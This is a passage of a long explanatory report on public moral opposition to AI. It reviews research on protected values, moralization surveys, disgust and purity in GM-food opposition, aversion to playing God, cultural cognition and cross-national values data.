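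In 1997 the psychologists Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca gave the name "protected values" to values that people say they won't trade for anything else. Researchers typically identify them by asking whether an act should be prohibited no matter how great its benefits. People with protected values also tend to ignore quantity, so that destroying one species seems as wrong as destroying several. And they often deny that upholding their value means giving anything up. Someone with a protected value against AI art may therefore also insist that AI art is useless. This would help explain why opponents in the surveys saw so little benefit in things that presumably benefit somebody.

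Philip Tetlock, who studied similar values under the name "sacred values", found that people can resent someone for even considering a trade-off. In one experiment, participants read about a hospital director who had to choose between spending a million dollars on a boy's life-saving transplant and spending it on the hospital's other needs. They thought worse of the director if he took a long time to decide, even if he chose to save the boy. When the choice was between two children, they thought better of him for taking a long time. So a pollster may offend some people by asking how accurate an AI priest would have to be.

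Protected values can be less rigid than they sound. In 2000 Baron and Sarah Leshner asked people to think of cases where the benefits would be large enough to justify breaking their rule, and some then stopped claiming the rule was absolute. People who say that nothing would change their minds may mean only that they haven't yet thought of anything that would.

Linda Skitka's moral conviction scale, described earlier, has no questions about trade-offs, so a high score isn't proof of a protected value. *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* adds that people experience their moral convictions as objective facts that hold for everyone, especially when they think others agree. A person's certainty that AI is morally wrong may therefore depend partly on whether they think their friends agree.

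### Moral language in the news

Victoria Oldemburgo de Mello, Michael Inzlicht, Yoel Inbar and colleagues applied these ideas to AI in *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint they have revised several times. It is the research behind the Marginal Revolution post quoted earlier.

In their first study, they searched 69,890 American news headlines from 2018 to 2024 for moral language. AI headlines were about as moralized as those about vaccines and genetically modified food, ranking slightly above both. Moral language surged after the releases of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch.

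The headline analysis is the only part of the research that follows moralization over several years. Inzlicht, introducing Oldemburgo de Mello's *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most* (2026), says that attitudes toward AI "have shifted from mere preferences into something moral". The headlines support that claim about journalism, but they are weaker evidence about the public because editors choose dramatic words to attract readers. Many moral words also describe practical problems. A headline about a chatbot that harms teenagers both reports an injury and condemns it, and a reader could share the concern without thinking AI is wrong in principle.

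### Would anything change their minds?

The next three studies asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Opposition ranged from 6% to 44% depending on the use, but most opponents said they would still object if AI proved safe and beneficial.

That is a majority of opponents, who are themselves only part of the public. If 44% of people oppose a use and just over half of them are immovable, immovable opponents make up about 22% of the population. If 6% oppose it, they make up about 3%. In his introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), Inzlicht also says that the people who moralize AI are a minority "despite how loud they are".

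Royzman's objection applies here too, since an opponent of AI companions may not believe that they could ever be harmless. Refusing to let a machine judge one's character can also look like a defence of human dignity when it rests on a doubt about the machine's accuracy. *Humans feel too special for machines to score their morals*, a study of AI systems that score people's moral character, found that people were less willing to accept such scoring when they expected the AI to get them wrong. They expected this partly because they overestimated how unusual their morals were.

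Opponents may also have a particular kind of AI in mind. In a survey of 150 Americans described in Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, most respondents disliked AI-generated art and thought human art had an emotional depth that machines "either can't or shouldn't reproduce". That phrase combines a factual claim with a value judgment. The same respondents were open to AI art if an artist heavily guided the machine. Someone who tells a pollster that nothing could make AI art acceptable might accept it with that guidance.

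Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found two other signs of moral opposition that do not require respondents to imagine a perfect AI, and these are the strongest reply to the disbelief objection. Most opponents were insensitive to quantity, meaning they thought a little of the practice was as wrong as a lot. They were also universalists, who think an act is wrong even in countries where people accept it. A person worried only about damage should think a million AI companions are worse than one. Distrust of the technology does not easily explain why someone would call them equally wrong, although some respondents may just have meant that both were wrong.

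A better test would copy Royzman's method. Researchers could ask opponents to suppose that an AI companion is harmless, ask whether they believe it, and count only those who do. If most of them still objected, the view that their opposition is a moral conviction would be much harder to dispute.

### One attitude or several?

Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize other uses too, which suggests a general reaction to AI. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method for finding hidden variables behind people's answers. A single hidden variable, or "latent factor", described the answers best. If people judged each use by its own risks and benefits, their answers about different uses should be only loosely related. For example, a person might object to AI lawyers because they invent cases, but not to AI art.

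This is compatible with Eriksson and colleagues' finding that people judge different uses very differently. Maria and Tom both rated AI sentencing well below AI scheduling, but Tom rated each two points lower than Maria did. One general attitude is enough to explain the gap between Maria and Tom. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues studied that kind of difference between people, whereas the model with five qualities mostly explained why sentencing scores worse than scheduling.

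The harder problem is deciding what the single factor is. Tom might have a moral objection to AI, or he might distrust the companies that make it, dislike new technology in general, or believe that every AI system makes things up. The last is a factual belief, and it would lower his opinion of AI lawyers, chatbots and companions all at once. A statistical model can show that answers rise and fall together, but the researchers have to interpret why.

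Researchers could narrow the possible explanations by measuring trust in technology companies and expectations of AI's accuracy, then checking whether moralization still forms a single factor among people who agree about both. One version of the preprint also reports that respondents gave their attitudes to other technologies, which should help separate a reaction to AI from a general wariness of new technology.

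### Practical reasons from moral opponents

People who saw AI as a moral issue usually gave practical reasons for opposing it. The researchers treat this as a sign of rationalization, and the post on Marginal Revolution says that when someone's objections to AI fail one after another, "you're probably not watching someone think".

Surveys that list people's concerns about AI can't show whether their opposition is practical or moral. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, concludes that people worry mainly about lost jobs, privacy and loss of control, and that ethical unease appears in particular contexts. In one of the surveys it covers, 53% of respondents around the world expected AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. Supporters of the practical view can take such answers at face value, but supporters of the moral view can reply that a moral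 opponent would mention practical worries too.

But a person can have several good reasons for objecting. Suppose a manager rejects an AI recruiter because it might leak applicants' data, favour men and annoy good candidates. If the supplier proves that the data is safe, she will naturally bring up the other two problems, without rationalizing. Her opposition should weaken, though, and end if the supplier solves all three. An objection that stays just as strong after a person has conceded every reason for it suggests rationalization, but an open-ended question about why people object can't identify those whose objections would persist in this way.

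Rationalization can also start from a practical concern rather than a moral one. The philosopher Josh May, in *why smart people make weak arguments*, suggests that intellectuals and creative workers feel anxious about their livelihoods and angry at big technology companies, so they use whatever argument against AI they can find. An illustrator who talks about AI's electricity use may really be afraid of losing her income. If so, a guaranteed income might do more to change her mind than a discussion of ethics.

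An opponent who says she objects to AI because it makes mistakes, but says she would still object if it were beneficial, has given two answers that don't fit together well. On the moral view, the second answer is sincere and the first is an excuse. But it is equally possible that the first was sincere and that she overstated her firmness when a stranger asked her to imagine being wrong.

### Turning down useful help

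In the final study, participants from two of the earlier surveys came back 75 or 573 days later for a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Those with higher moralization scores used it less. A score one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average person and someone who scores above 84% of people, was associated with 42% less AI use.

This is the best evidence in the preprint that moralization matters outside a questionnaire. These people gave up a benefit, which is harder than saying that nothing would change your mind. Because they answered the survey more than a year before the task, a passing mood is unlikely to have caused both their answers and their choices, and the choices can't have caused the answers.

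The gap doesn't rule out a common cause. People who distrust AI's accuracy, or who have never learned to use it well, might both moralize it and avoid it in the task. Someone may also have avoided AI for years before coming to object to it morally. And people turn down useful AI for reasons unrelated to morality, as the workers in Almog's study did when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. To show that moralization itself reduces AI use, researchers would have to change how strongly a randomly chosen group moralizes AI, then see whether that group uses it less.

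The 42% figure is also weak evidence of how many people are like Dev, who would presumably refuse to use AI at all. A fall of that size could come from a few people who never used AI or from many who used it slightly less often, and only the first group clearly treats AI as something no benefit can justify.

### A more modest conclusion

The researchers added evidence as they revised the preprint, and their conclusion became more cautious.

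| Version | Evidence | Finding about opponents | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Two survey studies | Most disregarded risks and benefits for three of four uses | Resistance is "rooted in moral beliefs rather than pragmatic considerations" |
| Fifth | Two survey studies | Most wouldn't change their views if AI proved beneficial | Aversion to AI is "often moral" |
| Four-study | Headlines, surveys and a grading task | Most were insensitive to consequences and quantity, and universalist | Resistance is "partly moral in nature" |

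The three uses in the second version were art, companionship and legal work. Chatbots appear to have been the exception, as one would expect on the practical view, since they are the kind of AI that most people have tried and can judge by results.

The second version also presented the single factor as evidence that moral attitudes come first and shape later rationalizations. The four-study abstracts call the factor a "generalized moral sentiment" and drop the claim about order, which is wise because a correlation between answers in one survey can't show which attitude came first. "Partly moral" is a fair description of the evidence, but the line about not watching someone think goes well beyond it.

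### How most jobs can become acceptable while most opponents stay put

Friis and Riley found that only about 12% of occupations were morally off limits, and that public support for automation nearly doubled when people imagined a better and cheaper AI. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues found that most opponents wouldn't change their minds. Both findings can be true of the same job, because the first is about occupations and the second is about opponents.

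Imagine that 100 people consider an AI that does the work of a travel agent. At first, 40 support it, 20 are undecided and 40 oppose it. Of the opponents, 22 say that nothing would change their minds, and the other 18 think the AI makes too many mistakes.

| | Support | Undecided | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's AI | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Better and cheaper AI | 78 | 0 | 22 |

Once the AI improves, the undecided and the 18 practical opponents support using it for the job. Support is then overwhelming, although most of the original opponents still object.

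The two projects also covered different uses of AI. Friis and Riley included many jobs, such as file clerk, that have little moral significance for most people. The other project focused on art, romance and law, which are much closer to the jobs that Friis and Riley's respondents wanted to protect. A study that concentrates on such uses will find more moral opposition than one that covers the whole economy.

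The wording also differed. Accepting an AI that outperforms people at lower cost is different from saying in advance that some benefit, however large, would change your mind. People who say that no benefit would change their minds may still accept a particular offer, just as Baron and Leshner's participants gave way when they thought of particular cases. Friis and Riley put both of their scenarios to the same people, so their data could show how many opponents switched when the AI improved, which the percentages of occupations don't show.

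## Purity, disgust and the sense that AI is unnatural

People can object to AI on moral grounds because it hurts workers, treats job applicants unfairly or deceives its users. They may also object out of concern for purity, the moral concern with contamination, degradation and the unnatural. Someone with this concern might object to a chatbot that hears confessions even if it comforted everyone who used it. If many people feel this way, evidence that AI is safe and useful won't reassure them. But much of the evidence on purity and technology is about food, and psychologists disagree about whether purity is a separate moral concern.

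### From rotten meat to moral rules

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt helped to develop, holds that moral judgments rest on several distinct concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Tormenting a dog, for example, violates care. In a story Haidt has used, a family eats its pet dog after the dog has died. This does the dog no harm, but most people quickly say that it is wrong, a reaction the theory attributes to purity.

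*The Association Between Disgust Sensitivity and Negative Attitudes Toward Homosexuality* summarizes the theory's claim that disgust and the purity foundation both evolved to keep people away from pathogens. On this account, the system reacts to superficial signs of danger, so people can feel repelled by things that couldn't infect them, perhaps including a tomato with added genes.

People can't catch a disease from a chatbot, so purity applies to AI only if it means more than avoiding germs. Many psychologists define it more broadly. *Aversion to playing God and moral condemnation of technology and science* (Waytz and Young, 2019) quotes a definition that covers sin, "the natural order of things" and the protection of the soul from degradation. An AI priest could violate purity in all of these senses.

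Researchers measure purity mainly with the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people how much certain considerations, such as whether someone "did something disgusting", matter when they judge right and wrong. Other researchers measure disgust sensitivity by asking how people react to things like mould and dog mess. Someone can have low disgust sensitivity and still care about purity. For example, a surgeon may be almost impossible to disgust but still believe that the body is sacred.

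Psychologists often blur the distinction between purity and disgust. According to the review *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, 86.7% of the articles it covered described impure acts as ones that elicit disgust. If researchers define purity by disgust, a finding that the two are related largely follows from the definition.

### The model case: genetically modified food

*Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food* (Scott, Inbar and Rozin, 2016) reports a 2013 survey of Americans whose age, gender and income matched those of the population. Of the 803 people who gave consistent answers, 515 (64%) opposed genetically engineering plants and animals. Of those opponents, 366 (71%) wanted it banned however large the benefits and however small the risks, and the researchers called them moral absolutists.

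They also asked whether a little genetic engineering was as wrong as a lot, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. Oldemburgo de Mello, Inbar and colleagues later looked for the same signs in opponents of AI.

Participants then imagined scenes such as a woman eating a tomato that scientists had modified to stay fresh longer, and rated their disgust from 1 to 9. Absolutists averaged 5.48, other opponents 4.42 and supporters 2.62. Absolutists also felt more anger than supporters, but once the researchers controlled for disgust, anger didn't distinguish absolutists from other opponents. On a separate questionnaire about everyday disgusting things, absolutists scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than other opponents.

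Perhaps people feel disgust at anything they consider absolutely wrong. To test this, Scott and colleagues asked about fishing that kills dolphins, which 72% of people opposed absolutely. Anger, but not disgust, distinguished these absolutists from milder opponents. This is some evidence, though from only one comparison, that modified food provokes a particular kind of moral reaction. Critics pointed out that people considered killing dolphins much worse than modifying food, and people may simply respond to more serious wrongs with anger.

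Absolute opposition also exists outside the United States. *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, by Inbar, Scott and Rozin, reports a later survey in which 93.1% of French opponents and 87.4% of German opponents said they would oppose such food whatever the risks and benefits.

In a pilot study with 355 people, Scott and colleagues also tested whether good arguments would change absolutists' minds. Some participants read ten arguments for genetically modified food, including that it could prevent blindness among the poor, before saying whether they were absolutely opposed to it. Of this group, 29% were absolutely opposed, compared with 35% of those who answered before reading the arguments, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. But the absolutists found even the best arguments unpersuasive, so the pilot doesn't show how they would respond if they believed the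 arguments.

### Disgusted, or creeped out?

Edward Royzman, who had earlier challenged the evidence for moral dumbfounding, suspected that "disgust" was the wrong word. People use it for spoiled milk, but also for politicians and train fares. He and two colleagues tried to find out what people meant by it.

Royzman, Cusimano and Leeman (2017), in *What lies beneath?*, asked 130 students to rate how disgusting they found seven unpleasant events, such as stepping in dog mess or sitting next to someone with red sores. In a separate session three weeks before or after, the students rated how far the same events provoked specific reactions, including nausea, gagging, loss of appetite and feeling "creeped out". Three weeks after the second session, they answered a seemingly unrelated survey about whether modified food, nuclear power and stem cell research should face restrictions whatever their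 benefits. The delays made it harder for students to guess what the researchers were looking for.

| Measure | Correlation with absolute opposition to modified food | Correlation with absolute opposition to all three technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Rating events "disgusting" | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Nausea, gagging and loss of appetite | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Feeling "creeped out" | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Traditionalism | 0.29 | 0.39 |
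| Purity questionnaire | 0.35 | 0.46 |

Students who were easily nauseated were no more opposed to genetically modified food than other students, but those who were easily creeped out were more opposed. When Royzman and colleagues asked some of the students what "creeped out" meant, they tended to associate it with nervousness about a possible threat. The researchers concluded that a kind of fear explained absolute opposition better than disgust did.

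If that is right, the objection is closer to a factual one. Someone who is uneasy because a technology might be dangerous could relax once they understand it. Royzman and colleagues suggest explaining how genetic engineering works rather than listing its benefits.

The purity questionnaire had the strongest correlations in the table, although the students' scores on it were largely unrelated to nausea. People may be able to care about purity without being easily nauseated. The questionnaire may also partly measure the objection it is supposed to explain. One item on the standard questionnaire says that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural, and another concerns God's approval. Someone who opposes modified food as unnatural will agree with the first.

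Inbar and Scott (2018), in *People respond to GM food with disgust more than fear*, replied that disgust involves both nausea and avoiding touching or standing near a source of infection, and that only one of the seven events involved food. They added evidence from 1,559 Americans, Germans and French people, who chose the facial expression that best matched their reaction to someone eating genetically modified food. For a modified apple, 23% chose a disgusted face and 19% a frightened one. For modified salmon, the figures were 31% and 20%.

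But the choice was between fear, disgust, anger and a neutral face, so someone who felt mildly suspicious had no obvious option. Cusimano, Royzman and colleagues (2018), in *Measurement is the core disgust problem*, showed how much this matters by asking people in three ways how they felt about genetic engineering for food. When absolutists had to choose between "angry" and "disgusted", 73% chose disgusted. When they had twelve options, 7% chose "grossed out", 27% "suspicious" and 22% "worried". When they described their thoughts in their own words, 4% used a word for disgust.

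The drop from 73% to 7% slightly overstates the case against the disgust theory. The longer list didn't include the word "disgusted", and many people might say that an injustice disgusts them but not that it grosses them out. Also, only 14% of respondents mentioned any feeling in answer to the open question. Even so, absolute opponents of modified food choose worry and suspicion so much more often that it is hard to maintain that most of them are revolted by it. *Reevaluating Moral Disgust* also reports four studies in which people who were sensitive to emotions other than disgust made harsher moral judgments.

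### Is impurity just perceived harm?

The psychologists Gray and Schein (2016) made a more fundamental objection in *No Absolutism Here*. They think people condemn genetically modified food because they believe it causes cancer or destroys the environment. Scientists may disagree, but people's moral judgments depend on the harm they perceive. Gray and Schein think this is true of all moral judgments, so concerns about purity are really perceptions of harm.

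They compare the question about modified food with asking whether child prostitution should be banned "no matter how great the benefits". Almost everyone would say yes, and would also struggle to imagine any benefits. By the survey's definition, these people are insensitive to harm, even though they object because of the harm to children.

The original researchers replied that they had never said absolutists see no harm. They used "absolutism" to mean a refusal to trade one value for another. Dev, who opposes AI whatever the benefits, may sincerely think AI is dangerous and still be an absolutist in this sense, if he would keep objecting after learning that it wasn't.

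Gray and Schein also analysed the survey data, and calculated that perceived risk accounted for 24% of the differences in support for restrictions, and disgust for about 1%. Among absolutists alone, risk mattered more than 30 times as much as disgust. They got these figures by squaring each factor's coefficient in a regression, which works only if the factors are unrelated. But people who found modified food disgusting also tended to think it risky. When the original researchers divided up the overlap, they got 30% for risk and 8% for disgust.

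Perceived risk clearly predicts who wants restrictions better than disgust does, but disgust is the better predictor of which opponents call their opposition absolute, by a factor of 2.7 in the original researchers' analysis. Gray and Schein accept that disgust best predicts who says this, but they doubt that people reliably know why they hold their views.

Another finding fits both theories. The link between perceived risk and support for restrictions was stronger among absolutists than among other opponents. Gray and Schein take this as evidence that absolutists care about harm after all. The original researchers reply that people with strong moral convictions tend to adjust their factual beliefs to match. A single survey can't show whether the convictions or the beliefs about risk came first.

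How this dispute is resolved would affect how much of the disagreement about AI is factual. Suppose Lena says that an AI girlfriend degrades the man who uses it. If she means that he will become lonelier, researchers can follow such men and find out. But if she would say the same of a man who became happier and made more friends, no study of his wellbeing could settle whether she is right, even if she calls the degradation a harm. Gray and Schein's theory makes a value disagreement factual only if "harm" means something that people on both sides could recognize and measure.

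Even then, evidence might not settle it. Gray and Schein themselves say that perceptions of harm are intuitive and sometimes insensitive to evidence.

### How much disgust explains by itself

The food survey gives a rough answer, because Scott and colleagues also measured perceived risk and benefit, trust in institutions such as agricultural companies, and religiosity. Disgust accounts for less of the difference in support for restrictions as the analysis includes more of these factors.

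| Factors in the analysis | Differences in support for restrictions that disgust accounts for |
|---|---|
| Disgust alone | 13% |
| Disgust and perceived risk, with the overlap divided between them | 8% |
| Disgust, after taking out everything it shares with risk, benefit, trust, religiosity, politics and demographics | At most 2% |

Perceived risk explains most of the fall. In the full analysis, neither trust nor religiosity had a significant independent link with support for restrictions. General disgust sensitivity accounted for less than half of one per cent of the variation, even less than disgust at modified food.

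The 2% is too low if disgust makes modified food seem dangerous, because the analysis then attributes some of disgust's effect to perceived risk. Scott and colleagues think this is likely, since people who know little about a technology often judge its risks by how they feel about it. But if people first hear that the food is dangerous and then find it disgusting as a result, even 8% is too high.

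These figures are for disgust, not purity. The purity questionnaire's correlations in Royzman and colleagues' study would correspond to 12% of the differences in opposition to modified food and 21% for the three technologies together. But those correlations come from 130 students and don't account for perceived harm, trust or religion. Purity probably contributes something of its own, but there is no good reason to think it is the main source of opposition even to modified food, which people eat.

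### Uploading a mind

Mind uploading, a speculative technology that would copy a person's brain into a computer, is closer to AI. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, 2023) summarizes earlier studies in which people who cared more about purity, or who were more sensitive to sexual disgust, approved less of mind uploading. Religious people also approved of it less in an American sample, but not in a Finnish one.

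It is odd that sexual disgust affects opinions of brain scans. It may reflect a generally traditional outlook, which was associated with opposition to new technology in Royzman and colleagues' study.

Laakasuo and colleagues had 1,007 people read a story about a scientist who injects himself with tiny robots. The robots replace his brain cells one by one and copy his mind to a computer. His body collapses, and he wakes up inside the computer. On a seven-point scale of moral approval, people who did not believe in an afterlife averaged 4.58, those who were unsure 4.21, and believers 3.91. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of things also approved a little less.

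A disagreement about whether a scientist was wrong to upload his mind to a computer may be partly about facts, even though it looks like one about values. Someone who believes in a soul that no computer could hold may think that he killed himself and left behind a talking copy, while a materialist may think that he survived. They could agree completely about how wrong suicide is and still judge him differently, and they could not find out by experiment who was right about the soul.

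The story also represents everyday AI poorly. It involves a dead body and an invasion of the brain, either of which might repel people who have no objection to chatbots.

### Playing God

People can see an act as "playing God" even when it doesn't involve the body. In a pilot study for Waytz and Young's research, participants said that airline executives who conspired to fix prices were playing God but not tampering with nature, while drivers who emitted carbon monoxide were tampering with nature but not playing God. The two ideas overlap but are distinct, so AI could provoke one without the other.

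In Waytz and Young's first study, one group of people rated how much 19 scientific procedures, such as human cloning, involved playing God, and another group rated how morally acceptable they were. Procedures that seemed more like playing God were rated less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.50. Because different people gave the two ratings, nobody could have marked a procedure down on both scales out of general dislike. But like Eriksson and colleagues' averages, the correlation doesn't explain why individuals disagree.

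A second study compared 365 individuals. People who saw a practice as playing God tended to find it less acceptable, with a correlation of −0.45 for genetically modified organisms and −0.43 for childhood vaccines. For drones that fire missiles autonomously, the closest example to AI, the correlation was −0.25, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation in how acceptable people found them. Religiosity, belief in God and politics didn't explain these correlations, but a general dislike of the practice might, since each person now gave both ratings.

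Waytz and Young also developed a scale of aversion to playing God, with statements such as "playing God is morally wrong". People who scored higher wanted to give less money to the National Science Foundation. In another study, participants divided 30 cents between a charity that promotes genetically modified rice to prevent vitamin A deficiency and one that took a different approach. Waytz and Young told them the rice was the better solution, but people with more aversion to playing God still tended to favour the other charity. The effect was small and was no longer significant after adjusting for religiosity, belief in God and politics.

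The scale would need some changes before anyone used it to study AI. One of its statements is that a "non-human authority" should govern some domains, and a supporter of government by AI could agree with that.

Some of this aversion may fade with time. In other studies, people were more likely to see a practice as playing God if it was new than if it was established, and they were less concerned about scientific practices after being reminded of an existing case. If the same is true of AI, some of the people who now call it unnatural may just mean that it is new.

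### Purity in people's reasons about AI

There is little direct evidence on how purity and disgust affect views of AI. Eriksson and colleagues found that people considered uses of AI less acceptable when those uses seemed unnatural, but "unnatural" can mean unfamiliar as easily as impure. Friis and Riley's respondents gave AI clergy a high score for moral repugnance, but a person can think something is wrong regardless of its benefits without feeling disgust.

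Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025), in *Why (Not) Use AI?*, looked for appeals to purity in people's own words. They showed 197 people five uses of AI each, either in jobs such as lawyer and telemarketer or in personal health. Participants said whether each use should be developed, explained why and described what would change their minds. A language model then identified which moral foundations their answers drew on.

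Care was mentioned most often, in 48% of answers. Purity came up most for an app that suggests healthier alternatives to foods people like, where it appeared in 27% of answers. About 90% of participants wanted that app developed, so those who mentioned purity were presumably thinking about healthy eating rather than contamination by machines. Answers that mentioned fairness tended to be more favourable to AI, and those that mentioned authority less favourable. Mentioning purity had no statistically significant link with whether people thought a use should be developed.

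About 30% of the reasons participants gave about an AI elementary school teacher appealed to a rule or called something inherently wrong, and across the survey, such reasons were associated with lower support. But the examples Mun and colleagues quote are mostly about human contact. One participant said an AI wouldn't have "human sympathy". Another said people need human interaction to learn properly, which is a causal claim that a school could test.

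This is only mild evidence against the purity explanation, because the ten uses didn't include art, romance or religion, where concerns about degradation seem most likely. And if Haidt is right that people have a quick feeling first and then look for respectable reasons, someone who found the AI teacher creepy might well have written about sympathy instead.

A better study would measure concern for purity, expected harm, trust in AI companies and religiosity in the same people, and ask them about AI companions, AI art and AI priests. The purity questions would have to avoid asking about what is unnatural, because otherwise they would partly measure the objection they were meant to explain. If purity still predicted opposition among people who expected no harm, those people would disagree over values with people who welcome these uses.

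## Worldviews, national values and political parties

People's views of AI may depend more on their whole outlook than on a single moral concern such as purity. According to the theory of cultural cognition, people tend to form beliefs about a risk that suit their idea of how society should work. For example, someone who admires entrepreneurs will more readily believe that their products are safe than someone who blames business for inequality. Few members of the public can check the evidence for themselves, so these preferences can strongly influence what they believe.

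If the theory is right, some disagreements that look factual come from different values. Ann and Ben differed only over how much a slowdown would reduce the risk of catastrophe. But suppose Ann estimated 5 percentage points because she distrusts big companies, and Ben estimated 1 point because he dislikes regulation. Reading the same new study of slowdowns might then move their estimates further apart.

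### The same paragraphs, opposite reactions

Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008), in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, tested this idea on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials on the scale of atoms and molecules. They surveyed about 1,850 Americans in December 2006. More than 80% had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology. About 90% nevertheless had an opinion on whether its risks outweighed its benefits, according to an overview from Pew Charitable Trusts (2009).

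The researchers used 30 questions to place each person on two scales. One runs from hierarchy, a preference for clear ranks and respect for authority, to egalitarianism. The other runs from individualism, the view that people should look after themselves, to communitarianism, the view that society should look after its members. Combining the scales gives four worldviews.

About 1,500 participants read only a neutral definition of nanotechnology. The other 350 or so also read two short paragraphs, one listing possible benefits, such as better treatments for disease and cheaper energy, and one listing possible risks, such as particles that harm people who breathe them in and monitoring devices too small to see. Everyone then said whether the risks or the benefits would be greater.

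Earlier surveys had found that people who knew more about nanotechnology liked it more, so many researchers expected information to increase public support. Kahan and colleagues expected information to divide people by worldview. The table shows average answers on a scale from 1 to 4, where higher scores mean more confidence that the benefits will outweigh the risks.

| Worldview | Definition only | Definition and balanced information | Difference |
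|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualists | 2.65 | 2.81 | +0.16 |
| Egalitarian individualists | 2.56 | 2.60 | +0.04 |
| Hierarchical communitarians | 2.63 | 2.47 | −0.16 |
| Egalitarian communitarians | 2.73 | 2.57 | −0.16 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 | −0.01 |

The information made almost no difference to the overall average, because some groups moved towards the benefits and others towards the risks.

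This also casts doubt on the earlier surveys. Among people who read only the definition, 81% of those already familiar with nanotechnology thought its benefits would outweigh its risks, compared with 47% of the rest. But the familiar group also worried less about mad cow disease and private gun ownership, and learning about nanotechnology can hardly have caused that. Their general outlook probably made them both less worried about risks and more curious about new technology.

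### How much weight the experiment can bear

Kahan and colleagues assigned the information at random, but its effects were small. Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians ended up 0.24 points apart, and both groups still leaned slightly towards thinking the benefits were greater.

The statistics are also fairly weak. The 350 people who read the extra paragraphs fell into four groups, averaging fewer than 90 people each. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only effects in the predicted direction and so make statistical significance easier to reach. Even then, the divergence between hierarchical and egalitarian people was significant only at the lenient 10% level. Most of the effect came from the individualism scale, since communitarians moved towards the risks by the same amount whether they were hierarchical or egalitarian. The published version, *Cultural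 cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology*, describes the results as "strong evidence" for cultural cognition, which seems overstated.

The same team ran a second experiment, which the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies summarizes. Participants read opposing arguments about nanotechnology, and the arguments again divided them when no advocate was named. This gives the theory some support, but independent researchers don't appear to have directly repeated the original experiment.

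The main challenge from outside the team concerns climate change. Critics of cultural cognition told people in an experiment that nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. In *Gateway illusion or cultural cognition confusion?* (2017), they argue that this message changed key beliefs about climate change and, through them, support for public action. They also report a large replication and point out that American liberals and conservatives had moved closer together on whether scientists agree. Kahan and Carpenter, in *Reply to ‘Culture versus cognition is a false dilemma’*, answer that laboratory research has discredited the "deficit model", which blames political conflict on the public's ignorance of science. Both sides want more research outside the laboratory.

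This dispute may be partly about different kinds of message. People who read that "nearly all experts agree" are given a conclusion, whereas those who read a paragraph of benefits next to a paragraph of risks have to decide which matters more. Most news about AI is closer to the second kind, since people hear well-known scientists contradict each other about whether it could kill everyone. This leaves a great deal of ambiguity, which cultural cognition may need in order to shape people's views.

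Kahan and colleagues warned that nanotechnology could become as divisive as nuclear power, though they didn't think this was inevitable. Almost two decades later, nanotechnology is still not a major political issue. People's worldviews can evidently affect their answers to a ten-minute survey without producing a lasting public conflict. Such a conflict probably also requires politicians and campaigners to take sides.

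### An early study of AI

O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) applied similar ideas to AI in *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* They surveyed 3,524 American adults about six uses of AI that matter for public policy. They also surveyed 425 technology workers taking an online master's degree in computer science. Individualism, egalitarianism, a general aversion to risk and scepticism about technology helped predict people's views on using and governing AI.

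Scepticism about technology is an odd thing to call a cultural value. Its connection with views of AI explains less than it first seems to, because a person who thinks new technology usually does more harm than good will naturally expect the same of AI. Individualism and egalitarianism are more informative, because a person could hold either without having any opinion about technology.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues also found that perceived benefit affected whether people supported using AI but not whether they supported regulating it. The practical view of public resistance therefore explains, at most, opposition to using AI and not support for regulating it. A more useful chatbot may attract more users without reducing the demand for rules, because people can enjoy a product and still want the government to inspect it. The technology workers supported using AI more than the public did,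 but they were no more supportive of regulating it. They were a convenience sample rather than a typical group of experts, and presumably few of them studied catastrophic risk.

### Forty thousand people in 24 countries

A study of Americans can't show whether the same values lead to the same opinions elsewhere. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) uses provisional data from the World Values Survey, which covers religion, family, politics and much else. The data cover 40,960 people in 24 countries, including Bangladesh, Canada, Egypt, Japan, Nigeria, Peru and the United States, but not China or India. Interviews began in 2024 or 2025, depending on the country.

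One question was whether AI is good or bad for humanity. About 12% of people had never heard of AI. Of the 33,803 who answered "good" or "bad", 57.4% said "good".

Flanders and Nungsari trained a statistical model to predict these answers from 287 other survey items. Given a random person who thinks AI is good and another who thinks it is bad, the model correctly identifies which is which about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

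The strongest predictor was whether people thought that science and technology make the world better. When the researchers built ten models for each country, this question ranked among the ten most useful at least once in all 24 countries and at least half the time in 20 of them. No other question did so in more than five. But removing it reduced the main model's success rate only from about 77% to 75%, because answers to other questions carry much of the same information.

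Optimism about science involves both factual beliefs and value judgments. Suppose Amina thinks that technology has made the world better because vaccines have saved millions of children, and Karl thinks it has made the world worse because people spend less time with their neighbours. They may agree on the facts and weigh them differently, or Karl may not know how many children used to die. The survey question combines a belief about what technology has done with a judgment of whether that was good, so its success as a predictor supports the worldview account but doesn't show that its predictive power comes from values.

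### Eleven profiles and no camps

Flanders and Nungsari then asked whether people with similar values have similar opinions of AI. They sorted everyone into eleven profiles using 243 survey items about values and social position, but left out the question on AI. Including it would have partly built differences in opinion of AI into the profiles. The table shows the three profiles most favourable to AI and three of the less favourable ones.

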